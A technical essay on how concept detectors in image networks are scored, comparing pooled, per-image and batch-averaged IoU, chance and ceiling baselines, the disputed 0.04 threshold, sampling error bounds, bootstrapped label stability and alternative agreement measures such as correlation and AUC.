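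If all images have the same number of positions, that number cancels and the ratio equals pooled IoU. The images were held out from the network's training, but the researchers also used them to choose each unit's best concept, so the chosen concept's score is still biased upward because it is the highest of many noisy scores. Automatic labels remove the problem of unlabelled images but introduce the segmentation model's mistakes. If the model labels a wolf as a dog and a unit matched to "dog" also activates on it, the score counts the wolf as a correct detection.

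| Method | Images in the calculation | Pooled IoU for A to D |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection (2017) | Those with a label from the concept's category | 0.40 if D has such a label, otherwise 0.52 |
| Net2Vec (2018) | Those that contain the concept | 0.52 |
| Bau and colleagues (2020) | All held-out images | 0.40 |

None of these rules is wrong, but they measure different things. The Net2Vec score measures how well the detector outlines a dog in images already known to contain one. The score over all images also depends on whether the detector responds to dogs rather than to animals, fur or lawns, which is closer to what people usually mean when they call a unit a dog detector.

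Two papers that use the same rule can still report different scores if their photographs differ. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) tested Net2Vec-style detectors for more than 50 concepts in seven networks, using objects cut out of labelled photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The detectors often did better on some kinds of background than on others, and some did poorly on roads, where a driving system most needs to notice an animal. Wild animals mostly appear among vegetation in ordinary photographs, so a test set of such photographs would give an inflated score. Pasting leaves unnatural edges, which may explain part of any drop from the original images but seem less likely to explain differences between pasted backgrounds.

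### A score for images without the concept

Per-image IoU needs an extra rule for images like D. The formula gives D a score of 0, which lowers the mean across images A through D to 0.24. If an image doesn't contain the concept and the detector marks nothing, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

In segmentation research, the choice of rule greatly affects scores. *What is a good evaluation measure for semantic segmentation?* (Csurka, Larlus and Perronnin, 2013) proposed a score of 0 for any class that a model predicts in an image where it is absent. Wang and colleagues leave such cases out of the average. When they applied both rules to one model's predictions on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with 150 labelled classes, the mean score was 20.2% with the zeros and 46.5% without them.

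Wang and colleagues defend leaving the cases out by arguing that a few stray pixels should not earn a full zero and are penalised anyway. In ordinary segmentation every pixel has one class, so a patch of road that the model labels "truck" also counts as missed road and lowers the score for road. This defence does not apply to a concept detector, which marks only one concept and has no other class whose score could fall. For tasks with a single foreground class, Wang and colleagues recommend scoring an image without the class as 0 if the model marks anything in it and 1 if the model marks nothing.

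This rule inflates the mean when a concept is rare. If 3 images out of 100 contain the concept, a detector that never marks anything gets a mean IoU of 0.97. Its pooled IoU is 0, because images where both masks are empty add nothing to either sum. For rare concepts, it seems safer to average only over images that contain the concept and to report the number of false alarms separately.

### Averages over batches

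Schwalbe reports pooled IoU but calculates it separately for each batch, a small group of images processed together, and then averages the batch scores. This way the program doesn't have to keep running totals, but the result depends on how the images are divided into batches.

| Grouping of A, B and C | Batch scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| A and B, then C | 0.60, 0.29 | 0.44 |
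| B and C, then A | 0.21, 0.67 | 0.44 |
| A and C, then B | 0.57, 0.00 | 0.29 |
| One at a time | 0.67, 0.00, 0.29 | 0.32 |

One of the groupings gives a lower score than either the pooled calculation or the per-image mean. With many batches, the effect of which images are grouped together should largely average out. Batch size still matters, because using small batches is closer to scoring each image separately, and using large ones is closer to pooling all the images. Wang and colleagues describe the same effect in training. Common software calculates IoU-based losses on the few images that fit on one processor, so the networks behave as though trained for per-image scores.

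Schwalbe also trained on smaller batches than Net2Vec did. If the scoring batches were smaller too, the old and new detectors were scored with slightly different measures. This is very unlikely to explain the whole improvement on body parts, but it makes the exact size of the gain uncertain.

### What segmentation research recommends

Csurka and colleagues made an early case for scoring each image separately. A method that does moderately well on every image can get the same pooled score as one that does very well on some images and fails on others. Per-image scores also let researchers run statistical tests, count the images that reach a required quality, and compare scores with human judgements, since people judge one image at a time. Scoring each image separately also reduces the influence of large objects.

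The choice changed a result in their own experiments. On the PASCAL VOC 2011 photographs, a simple method that smooths its predictions over small regions of similar pixels had the best pooled score of five methods, 28.1% against 27.3% for a more elaborate one. The elaborate method won on per-image scores, 41.5% against 40.9%. These differences are small, and on the 2007 photographs both calculations gave the same order. The per-image scores are much higher, probably because each one averages over only the classes in that image. One of those classes is nearly always background, which is easy to get right, whereas in the pooled scores background is only one of 21 classes.

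Wang and colleagues examined the question on a larger scale, with 15 models and 12 datasets. The ranking of the models hardly changed between pooled and per-image scores, but for individual classes the choice could make a large difference. On Cityscapes, DeepLabV3 had a pooled IoU of 81.5% for trucks and UNet, an older model, had 65.6%, but their per-image scores were 53.9% and 53.0%. UNet did badly on trucks that were close to the camera and filled much of the picture. It did about as well as DeepLabV3 on the rest. Researchers score concept detectors one concept at a time, so, as with trucks, no average over many classes evens out such differences.

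*Metrics reloaded* recommends calculating scores per image first and combining them afterwards, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. A thousand photographs containing millions of pixels therefore provide closer to a thousand independent observations than to millions. This is a strong argument against treating pixels as independent when estimating the uncertainty of a score, but a weaker one against pooled IoU itself, since researchers can estimate a pooled score's uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole images at random and recalculating it.

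Wang and colleagues want per-image scores and an average over the worst images for each class to be reported alongside the pooled score. On PASCAL-Context, one of the collections in Broden, their models' mean per-image scores ranged from 46% to 60%, but every model scored 0% on the worst 1% of images.

Csurka and colleagues also advise giving less weight to images with very low scores, because people in a preliminary study could not rank segmentations that were all far from the correct one. That advice suits a comparison of good segmentation methods, but it would be harmful for concept detectors, because an evaluation of them should find complete misses.

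### What a paper needs to state

A name such as "set IoU" is not enough to reproduce a score. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* says it uses set IoU, following Fong and Vedaldi as well as Schwalbe, but its formula sums over the positions of a single mask and not over images. The reported figures could be pooled scores, means of per-image scores or means over batches. For images A to C, these three methods would give 0.52, 0.32 and, with batches of two, either 0.29 or 0.44.

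A reproducible report gives the formula with its sums written out, including the sum over images, and gives the batch size if the score is a mean over batches. It also states which images are included in those sums, what happens to images with empty masks, and whether the mean includes zeros. If the score averages several concepts, the report states whether each concept or each image has equal weight.

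The report should also state the size of the masks. Pooled IoU counts pixels, so an image with twice the width and height has four times the weight. If only A were enlarged this way, pooled IoU would rise from 0.52 to 0.62 with no change in the detector. Resizing all masks to the same dimensions before counting avoids this.

Authors can answer most of these questions by publishing the number of reference pixels, predicted pixels and shared pixels for every image and concept. The union is the sum of the first two counts minus the third. Readers can then calculate pooled IoU, per-image IoU or F1, with or without the zeros, over any selection of the images.

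## What counts as a high or low score

Even a fully specified IoU is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what a detector could score without recognising the concept, and what it could score if it recognised the concept perfectly. MIT CSAIL lists the best label and score for each of the 256 units in one network's conv5 layer. The highest score, 0.19, belongs to a car detector, and only 16 units reach 0.10. Segmentation models often score several times higher, but researchers train them to outline objects, whereas a single unit can mark only a small share of the pixels.

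### Scoring without recognising anything

A mask that covers every scored pixel contains all of the concept's pixels. The intersection is then the concept's area, and the union is the whole area. If the concept fills a share q of the scored pixels, the mask scores

IoU = q / 1 = q

A detector that has learned nothing can score an IoU of 0.04 on a concept that fills 4% of the pixels by marking every pixel. Schwalbe compared Net2Vec's results for object parts with this baseline and found that their average IoU, less than 0.05, was no better.

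This baseline matters most for concept vectors, because a combination of units can mark a large part of an image. If the 256 units of conv5 fired independently, each at 0.5% of positions, at least one would be active at 1 − 0.995^256 of the positions, or 72%. A single unit cannot mark nearly as much, so a fairer comparison for it is a random mask of the same size. If a mask covers a share p of the pixels and is unrelated to the concept, its expected score is roughly

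IoU = pq / (p + q − pq)

If a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and the concept fills 5%, the IoU expected by chance is 0.0046. Chance IoU never exceeds the fraction of pixels the mask covers, however large the concept is, so a single unit that scores 0.04 with this mask size is at least eight times above chance. A concept vector that scores 0.04 on a concept filling 5% of the pixels does worse than a mask that covers everything, which would score 0.05.

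Knowing where things usually appear in photographs can also raise IoU. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) tested a method that gives each pixel the label most common at that location in the training images, so its prediction is the same for every image. It scored roughly 10% IoU, averaged over classes. Street scenes have a very regular layout, with road at the bottom and sky at the top, so the same method would probably score lower on photographs as varied as Broden's.

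### The highest score a single unit can reach

The activation threshold also limits how high a unit's IoU can be. Suppose a unit marks 0.5% of all scored pixels, all correctly. If the concept fills 5% of the pixels, the intersection is 0.5% and the union is 5%, so the IoU is 0.1. Replacing a correct pixel with a wrong one would make the intersection smaller and the union larger, so 0.1 is the highest score any unit with this threshold can get on this concept.

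If a unit marks a fraction p of the pixels and a concept fills a fraction q, the highest possible IoU is p/q when the concept is larger than the marked area. When the concept is smaller, the maximum is q/p, because the unit has to mark some pixels outside the concept. A unit that marks 0.5% of the pixels can therefore reach an IoU of 0.3 only for concepts that fill between 0.15% and 1.7% of them. These limits are approximate because enlarging the activation map slightly changes how much area the unit marks.

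Both limits can change depending on which images are scored. The table compares scoring on all images with scoring only on images that contain the concept, as Fong and Vedaldi do. It uses three invented concepts: a colour that fills 30% of every image, an animal that fills 20% of one image in ten, and a rare object that fills 10% of one image in a hundred.

| Concept | Marking everything, all images | Marking everything, images with the concept | Best possible unit, all images | Best possible unit, images with the concept |
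|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Animal | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rare object | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

No unit could reach 0.04 for the colour. This may partly explain why "red" is the only colour among the 102 units that pass 0.04 in the MIT CSAIL list, although later layers also tend to respond less to colours. If only images containing the concept are scored, a perfect unit for the animal would score barely higher than a mask that covers everything. The rare object's maximum score under the same rule is 1.00, because the unit's surplus activations can fall in images that are not scored.

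### Small objects on coarse maps

A detector can also score badly because the activation map is too coarse to outline the object. For example, a square object the size of one grid cell may cover a quarter of each of four neighbouring cells. If all four cells are active, the mask is four times as large as the object and the IoU is 0.25. Fewer active cells give an even lower IoU. With only one, the intersection is a quarter of a cell and the union is one and three-quarters, so the IoU is 0.14.

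The limit rises quickly for larger objects. With the same half-cell offset, an object two cells wide covers one cell completely, half of each of four others, and a quarter of each of four more. The best mask made of whole cells includes the fully covered and half-covered cells. Its intersection with the object is 3 cells and their union is 6, so it scores 0.50. The best score is 0.62 for an object three cells wide and 0.73 for one five cells wide. Enlarging the map before applying the threshold gives smoother outlines, so masks made that way can score somewhat higher or lower.

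This helps explain why, in Fong and Vedaldi's tests, GoogLeNet's 7 by 7 layer scored worse than the 14 by 14 layers of VGG16 and of GoogLeNet itself. One cell covers 2% of the image on a 7 by 7 map but 0.5% on a 14 by 14 map, so an object one cell wide on the coarser map is two cells wide on the finer one.

Coarse maps cannot explain why scores are generally so low. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2016) measured the effect of resolution alone by shrinking the reference masks of PASCAL photographs, enlarging them again and scoring the results against the originals.

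| Reduction in width and height | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| 8 times | 96.4% |
| 16 times | 92.8% |
| 32 times | 86.1% |
| 64 times | 73.3% |
| 128 times | 50.9% |

PASCAL photographs are typically about 500 pixels wide. Shrinking them by a factor of 32 leaves about 16 cells across, close to the 13 of AlexNet's conv5, and shrinking them by a factor of 64 leaves about 8, close to GoogLeNet's 7. A detector that recognised every object perfectly could therefore average an IoU of 0.7 or more on maps this coarse. The limit would be lower for Broden's many small parts, but the coarse grid does not explain an IoU as low as 0.05 for "building".

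### The dispute over 0.04

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its pooled IoU exceeds 0.04. They argue that a different threshold would change the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. Zhou and colleagues repeat this argument in the longer account.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a philosophical review of the evidence that networks store concepts in single units, finds the threshold surprisingly low and unexplained. Even the best example that Bau and colleagues show has an IoU of only about 0.3. In ResNet, the network they rate as most interpretable, only a small fraction of units exceed 0.04, and those units match only about a quarter of the concepts. As many as 37 units match "airplane", which does not fit the idea of one unit per concept. (Freiesleben also objects that overlap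 does not show whether the network uses the unit for that concept.)

An IoU of 0.04 means that the area marked by both the unit and the concept is 4% of the area marked by either. This is not quite the same as highlighting the same regions in 4% of cases, which is how Freiesleben treats it. For a unit that marks 0.5% of the pixels, the same IoU can result from very different behaviour, depending on the size of the concept.

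| Concept's share of scored pixels | Marked pixels that show the concept | Concept's pixels that the unit marks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 8% |
| 1% | 12% | 6% |
| 5% | 42% | 4% |
| 12.5% | 100% | 4% |

When a concept fills 12.5% of the pixels, a unit that scores 0.04 makes no false detections, and its score is low only because it marks so few pixels. Freiesleben's objection is much stronger for small concepts. When a concept fills 1% of the pixels, a unit with the same score is wrong about nearly nine in ten of the pixels it marks. Calling that unit a detector for the concept seems generous, even though it does far better than chance.

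The threshold also doesn't separate two distinct groups of units. In the MIT CSAIL list, 102 of the 256 units pass at 0.04, but about 118 would pass at 0.035 and about 90 at 0.045. The number of detectors claimed for a network therefore depends on the cut-off. Bau and colleagues defend the threshold for comparisons between networks, which doesn't settle whether a particular unit's score justifies its label.

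Researchers still use the threshold. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, count a detector as interpretable if its IoU exceeds 0.04, but they also report two scores that need no threshold:

S¹ = ∫₀¹ (number of detectors with IoU ≥ ξ) dξ

S² = ∫₀¹ (number of distinct concepts with a detector at IoU ≥ ξ) dξ

A detector with an IoU of 0.2 counts at every threshold ξ up to 0.2, so it adds 0.2 to S¹. S¹ is therefore the sum of all the detectors' IoU scores. S² is the sum over concepts of the best IoU among the detectors with that label, so a second dog detector with a lower IoU adds nothing to S².

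Doumanoglou and colleagues applied both kinds of measure to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained to classify places. They compared the layer's 512 units with 512 features that their own method found without concept labels, and with 512 principal components. Principal components are perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation in the activations as possible.

| Detectors | Number above 0.04 | Distinct concepts above 0.04 | S¹ | S² |
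|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single units | 414 | 204 | 34.61 | 18.74 |
| Principal components | 180 | 63 | 19.41 | 5.62 |
| Learned features | 407 | 264 | 52.51 | 37.78 |

Slightly more single units than learned features score above 0.04, but the learned features lead by half on S¹, so the ordering can depend on the threshold. Bau and colleagues compare networks by the number of distinct concepts. Here that measure gives the same order as S², although it greatly understates the learned features' lead. This supports their defence, at least for that measure and in one network. A weakness of S¹ is that a hundred detectors with an IoU of 0.01 add as much to it as one perfect detector.

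### Comparison with randomly rotated units

The chance level of 0.005 applies to one unit and one concept. Network Dissection searches 1,197 concepts for the best match to each unit, so the best score expected by chance is higher. Rotating a layer's axes at random gives a baseline that accounts for this, because the rotated units go through the same search.

In AlexNet's conv5, each rotated unit mixes all 256 original units with a typical weight of about 1/16, because the squared weights add up to 1. A full rotation cut the number of distinct concepts with a detector above an IoU of 0.04 by 80%. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the number fell steadily as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects. The number of concepts fell in both, and it fell further in the network trained on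 places, which had more to begin with.

Most of the matches above 0.04 therefore depend on the particular directions of the units. But random mixtures of units still matched a fifth as many concepts, so passing 0.04 is only moderate evidence that a unit is special. Some of these matches may not be due to chance alone, since a random mixture can happen to give a large weight to a useful unit.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the source of the contrary claim described earlier, Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated each direction, including pictures of handwritten digits. They found that these images shared a theme for both single units and random directions. Zhou and colleagues found one rotated unit that fits both results. Its top images consistently show heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best original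 unit for "head". A random direction can therefore look meaningful at its highest activations and still match a concept poorly overall.

The 80% figure does not apply to every network. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, argue that units are special because of the activation function. In these networks it is usually ReLU, which acts on each unit separately and replaces negative values with zero. If two units have values of 3 and −1, applying ReLU and then adding gives 3, while adding first and then applying ReLU gives 2. The next layer can easily compensate for swapping two units or multiplying one by a positive number, but it generally cannot undo a mixture made before ReLU. Without an activation function it could undo any rotation, so training would not favor one set of axes over another.

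Godfrey and colleagues tested this by removing the activation function from the output of the layer they examined in a ResNet-50. They also tested ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network with no activation function at that point. In both networks, rotation did not reduce the share of units that Network Dissection counted as interpretable. Their second experiment, on a small network that classifies photographs, also supports the explanation. They mixed the units before the activation function, froze the layers up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell considerably more after a random rotation than after swapping and rescaling units. Zhou and colleagues had found almost no loss of accuracy, but they rotated the activations after ReLU, where the next layer can undo the change.

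In layers without an activation function, a researcher therefore has little reason to expect single units to score better than arbitrary mixtures of them. The principal components in ResNet18 also rotate the axes, and they match 69% fewer concepts than the units do. This result is consistent with the ReLU explanation but only suggestive, because the rotation was not random.

### How much a score could change with other images

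A measured IoU is an estimate based on a limited set of images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a bound on its error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|measured IoU − true IoU| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2U) )

where U is the number of samples in the union. The reasoning is that IoU is a proportion, namely the share of the samples in the union that are also in the intersection. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, limits how far such a proportion can stray from its true value.

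U is the number of samples in the union, as in the derivation in the paper's appendix. The paper's summary of its bounds instead defines the counts as proportions of the dataset, which cannot be right. If 5% of 10,000 samples are in the union, U is 500 and the bound at 95% confidence is 0.061. With proportions, U would be 0.05 and the bound would be about 6, although IoU cannot exceed 1. The bound also would not shrink as the dataset grew.

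Even the correct bound is larger than the acceptance threshold of 0.04. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 18,400 samples in the union. The bound is cautious, though, because it has to hold for any true IoU, and measured proportions vary less when the true value is near zero than when it is near one half. If the true IoU is 0.04 and U is 500, the usual approximation for proportions gives an error of about 0.017 in either direction, so most measured scores would fall between 0.023 and 0.057. A unit just above the threshold could therefore easily fail on a second set of images.

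Choosing the best label from a long list requires a bound that holds for every concept at once, because an error in any score could change the choice. Yan and colleagues divide δ by the number of concepts and show that the chosen concept's true score is then within twice the bound of the best available one. With 1,197 concepts and 500 samples in each union, the bound is 0.104, so the chosen concept's true score could be as much as 0.21 below the best, which makes the guarantee useless for scores of this size. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.02 would require about 54,000 samples in each union.

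### Pixels are not independent samples

The bound assumes independent samples. In the analysis by Yan and colleagues, each sample is a whole image with one activation value and one label. Network Dissection instead counts pixels, and neighbouring pixels are not independent. For example, a single activation at AlexNet's conv5 determines the values for a square of nearly 300 pixels.

Suppose a concept appears in 50 images, with 5,000 pixels in the union for each. Treating all 250,000 pixels as independent gives an error bound of 0.003. Treating each image as one sample gives 0.19. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates where the truth lies between these extremes. If each image contributes m pixels and ρ is the correlation between two pixels of the same image, n pixels are worth about

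n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 250,000 pixels are worth about 500, and the bound is 0.061. A typical scene concept in Broden has 38 images, so its score is uncertain however many pixels those images contain.

The images in a dataset may not be independent of each other. Bau and colleagues, for example, built Broden by merging five collections with different purposes. Yan and colleagues nonetheless consider independence a mild assumption that most methods meet. At best, the error estimate describes how much the score would vary over new images collected in the same way. It does not cover a change of setting, such as animals on roads instead of in fields.

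### Rare concepts

Yan and colleagues also simulated the error for a common and a rare concept. For each, they set the true frequencies, drew 1,000 random datasets and recorded the margin of error that contained 95% of the measured scores. The simulated unit was active on 5% of samples. The common concept appeared in 5% of samples and overlapped with the unit's activity in 3%, for a true IoU of 0.43. The rare concept appeared in 0.1% and overlapped in 0.09%, for a true IoU of 0.018.

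IoU remained fairly stable for the rare concept because the union includes every sample on which the unit is active, so it stays large even when the concept is scarce. Some other measures became much less reliable. But a small absolute error in IoU can still be large compared with a small score. With 10,000 samples, the intersection is expected to contain 9 samples for the rare concept and 300 for the common one. The typical error is about 0.006 for the rare concept, a third of its score, and 0.019 for the common one, about 4% of its score.

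The rare case also shows that a fixed threshold can mislead. The unit responds to 90% of the samples with the concept, but because it is active fifty times as often as the concept appears, its IoU can't exceed 0.02. Its actual IoU is 0.018, so a threshold of 0.04 would reject it. Rejection may still be reasonable, because 98% of the unit's activations occur without the concept, but you can't tell from the score alone that the unit rarely misses the concept.

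In a second simulation, each unit had 1,000 candidate concepts with frequencies between 0.01% and 10%. The gap between the chosen concept and the best one shrank roughly with the square root of the number of samples. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many images, which is a lot of work when people have to outline every object.

### Testing whether a label is stable

Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets from the one they have. Yan and colleagues draw images at random with replacement until the new dataset is as large as the original, so some images appear several times and others not at all. They then search again for each unit's best label, and repeat this 100 times. Drawing whole images avoids treating neighbouring pixels as independent.

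Each unit gets a set of possible labels. Labels are added, starting with the most frequent, until the set covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. The network has to process each image only once because the runs can share the stored activations. For CLIP-Dissect, which names units using a model trained on images and text, 100 runs added only about 30% to the computing time.

For Network Dissection, stability varied greatly between networks. The table includes ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches.

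| Network | Average share of runs that gave the most common label | Average number of labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 |

A typical ConvNeXt unit changed its label in most runs, so a single run of Network Dissection is weak evidence of what the unit detects. The rotation experiment by Godfrey and colleagues suggests a reason. If ConvNeXt's units are no more special than random mixtures of units, many concepts may fit each unit about equally badly. The lack of an activation function at the output of each block cannot be the whole explanation, because vision transformers usually lack one too, and the labels for ViT-B/16 were the most stable of all.

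Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection gains stability from using the location of each concept. CLIP-Dissect does not use locations, and its most common label appeared in only 66.9% of runs for ResNet-50 and 51.2% for ViT-B/16. For ConvNeXt, however, CLIP-Dissect was the more stable method, at 53.7%.

They also derive a minimum probability that the set contains the right label, provided this label is on the list and beats every other concept by a clear margin. The proof treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all draw on the same original images. If the wrong concept happens to score highest on those images, it will probably score highest in most of the runs too. The frequencies are therefore more useful for identifying unstable labels than for confirming stable ones. A stable label can also be a poor match, since a concept with an IoU of 0.02 will win every run if all the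 others score 0.01.

Bootstrapping is most informative when several concepts have nearly equal scores. For example, Fong and Vedaldi show that AlexNet's unit 66 appears to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. A new sample of images could change which of the three animals scores highest, and all three names together would describe the unit better than "sheep" alone.

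## IoU compared with other measures of agreement

IoU is one of many ways to compare a unit's activations with labels, and another measure may give the same unit a different label. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures, combining those used in 19 earlier studies with some standard statistics. They mainly checked whether each measure scores the correct label above labels that are too narrow or too broad.

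### A unit that responds to pets

Their introductory example is a unit that responds only to pets. The six test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active on the first three. In the table, precision is the share of the unit's activating images that show the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's images that activate the unit.

| Label | Images with the label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
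|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose a unit activates on exactly the images that show a pet. Its precision is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", because every image that activates it shows an animal. Its recall is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat", because every image of a dog or cat activates it. Its IoU is 1 only for "pet", because the union includes both images that activate the unit without showing the concept and images that show the concept without activating the unit.

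The table uses precision and recall as segmentation researchers do, with the unit predicting the label. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as predicting the unit, so what they call recall is precision here, and vice versa. The direction of prediction does not affect IoU, F1, accuracy or correlation, but it does affect some other measures. Human ratings of top-activating images measure only precision, so they cannot show that a label is too broad.

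### Removing and adding labels

The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the images that have it, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random other images until twice as many have it, to imitate a label that is too broad. If the original label was correct, both changes should lower the score. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every measure to between 0 and 1 and counted the units whose score fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a measure's score had to fall for over 90% of units in both tests, on real networks and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

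The percentages below are averages over eight sets of real units, six from image models and two from language models.

| Measure | Score fell with labels missing | Score fell with labels added | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
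| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |

Correlation is the ordinary Pearson coefficient between activations and labels. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages. AUPRC is the area under a curve of precision against recall. With yes-or-no labels, the version that passed is close to precision multiplied by recall when the concept is rare, so either kind of error lowers it. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random image without it. (The paper calls this version "inverse AUC". Its other version, which treats the label as the prediction, passes the missing-labels test and fails the extra-labels test.)

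Because random changes to labels may not resemble real mistakes, Oikarinen and colleagues also tested ImageNet labels with real subcategories and broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. IoU fell for 92% of units with the narrower label and almost 100% with the broader one, close to the results for random changes.

Correlation passes the extra-labels test only on a representative sample of images. Some studies reduce labelling by drawing half their images from those that activate a unit most. With this sampling, correlation fell for only 60% of units in the test.

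### Why accuracy and AUC fail on rare concepts

Suppose 10 of 10,000 images show a concept, and a unit is active on exactly those 10. The first row of the table gives the unit's scores against the correct labels, and the other two rows give its scores against labels altered as in the tests.

| Labels | IoU | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 correct | 1.00 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 5 removed | 0.50 | 0.9995 | 0.9997 |
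| 10 wrong ones added | 0.50 | 0.9990 | 0.7500 |

Accuracy hardly changes because nearly all the images neither show the concept nor activate the unit, and each counts as a correct answer. AUC falls when wrong labels are added but hardly changes when correct ones are missing, because the five images that lost their labels are grouped with 9,990 images without the concept. In the simulations, most of the measures that failed did so only when concepts were rare. This problem particularly affects sparse autoencoder features, which are active on very few images by design.

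Accuracy can still mislead when there are equal numbers of images with and without the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of a ResNet50 to recognise 148 objects from Broden. For each object, they then collected images without it that the classifier had wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier to recognise those images. The second classifiers were trained without any labelled examples of the object, yet they averaged 74% accuracy at recognising it, compared with 81% for the first ones. Both sets of classifiers probably relied on things that often appear with the object, such as its usual surroundings. Broden leaves some objects unlabelled, so a few of the "wrongly accepted" images may have contained the object, but that seems unlikely to explain such a small gap. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend checking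 where in the image a detector responds, which IoU on pixels does, unlike accuracy on whole images.

### Units whose concept is known

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units with a known correct label, such as the output units of an image classifier. They used each measure to score every unit against every label, then checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A measure gets a result of 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect pair. Over ten setups, the average result was 0.877 for correlation, 0.867 for cosine similarity, 0.841 for AUPRC, and 0.814 for both IoU and F1. IoU and F1 have the same result because they always rank pairs in the same order.

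Recall scored 0.804, just below IoU, although it fails the missing-labels test. Most of the wrong labels in this experiment were unrelated to the unit, and recall is enough to reject those. The experiment is therefore a weaker check on labels that are nearly right.

Cosine similarity scores high but is sensitive to a constant added to every activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in a network trained to recognise attributes of birds, its score fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other measures' scores did not change. Such a constant is unrelated to what a unit detects, because the next layer of the network can easily compensate for it. Correlation avoids the problem by subtracting the average first.

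### What thresholding discards

Unlike correlation, IoU treats all activations above the threshold the same. Suppose that two of ten images show dogs, two others show cats, and the threshold is 1. One unit has activations of 10 on the dogs and 2 on the cats, while another has 2 on the dogs and 10 on the cats. Both are 0 on the other six images. Both units have an IoU of 0.5 for "dog", but the first unit's correlation with "dog" is 0.98 and the second's is −0.05.

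Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that correlation did better partly because it keeps this information, and partly because no single threshold suits every unit. The detailed results support the second reason. In ImageNet, every class has the same number of test images, so one threshold can suit all the output units, and correlation led IoU by only 0.001. Adding broader categories of different sizes increased the lead to 0.064. The two set-ups with bird attributes, which also vary in frequency, account for about 70% of correlation's average lead across all ten set-ups. Network Dissection also uses one threshold rule for concepts of every size, so it probably has the same weakness.

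A few extremely high activations can dominate a correlation, and a unit that responds reliably but with very uneven strength will have a lower correlation than one that responds evenly.

### From whole images to pixels

These experiments gave each image, or each word fragment in the language models, one activation and one label. They did not score masks. Accuracy should also fail on rare concepts when it is computed over pixels, because the failure depends only on how rare the concept is, and most objects fill a small part of an image. The ranking of the measures that passed is less certain to hold for masks.

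IoU passed the test, but that result may not fully carry over to pixel scores with a tight activation threshold. The unit in the earlier example has an IoU of 0.04 and marks 0.5% of all pixels, all correctly, for a concept that fills 12.5%. If half the labels disappear at random, the intersection falls to 0.25% and the union to 6.5%, so IoU only drops to 0.038, a change far smaller than the sampling error of a typical score. If the number of labels doubles instead, IoU falls to 0.02. With a tight threshold, IoU on pixels can therefore detect a label that is too broad but can hardly detect one that is too narrow. A similar effect may explain why IoU fell for only 57% of units when labels were missing in one of the eight sets, the output units of a ResNet18 trained on places.

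The results are also less certain for hidden units. Oikarinen and colleagues had no known correct labels for these units in the label tests, so they treated the label with the highest IoU as correct, which may have favoured IoU. The known-concept experiment used only units trained to represent a concept, and the researchers caution that hidden units may behave differently.

### The case for AUC

AUC fails on missing labels, but it has practical advantages. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) present INVERT, which averages a unit's activation map into one number per image and chooses the label with the highest AUC. They object that IoU requires outlined objects, takes a lot of computation, and has no test of significance, even though its scores are often so small that they might be due to chance.

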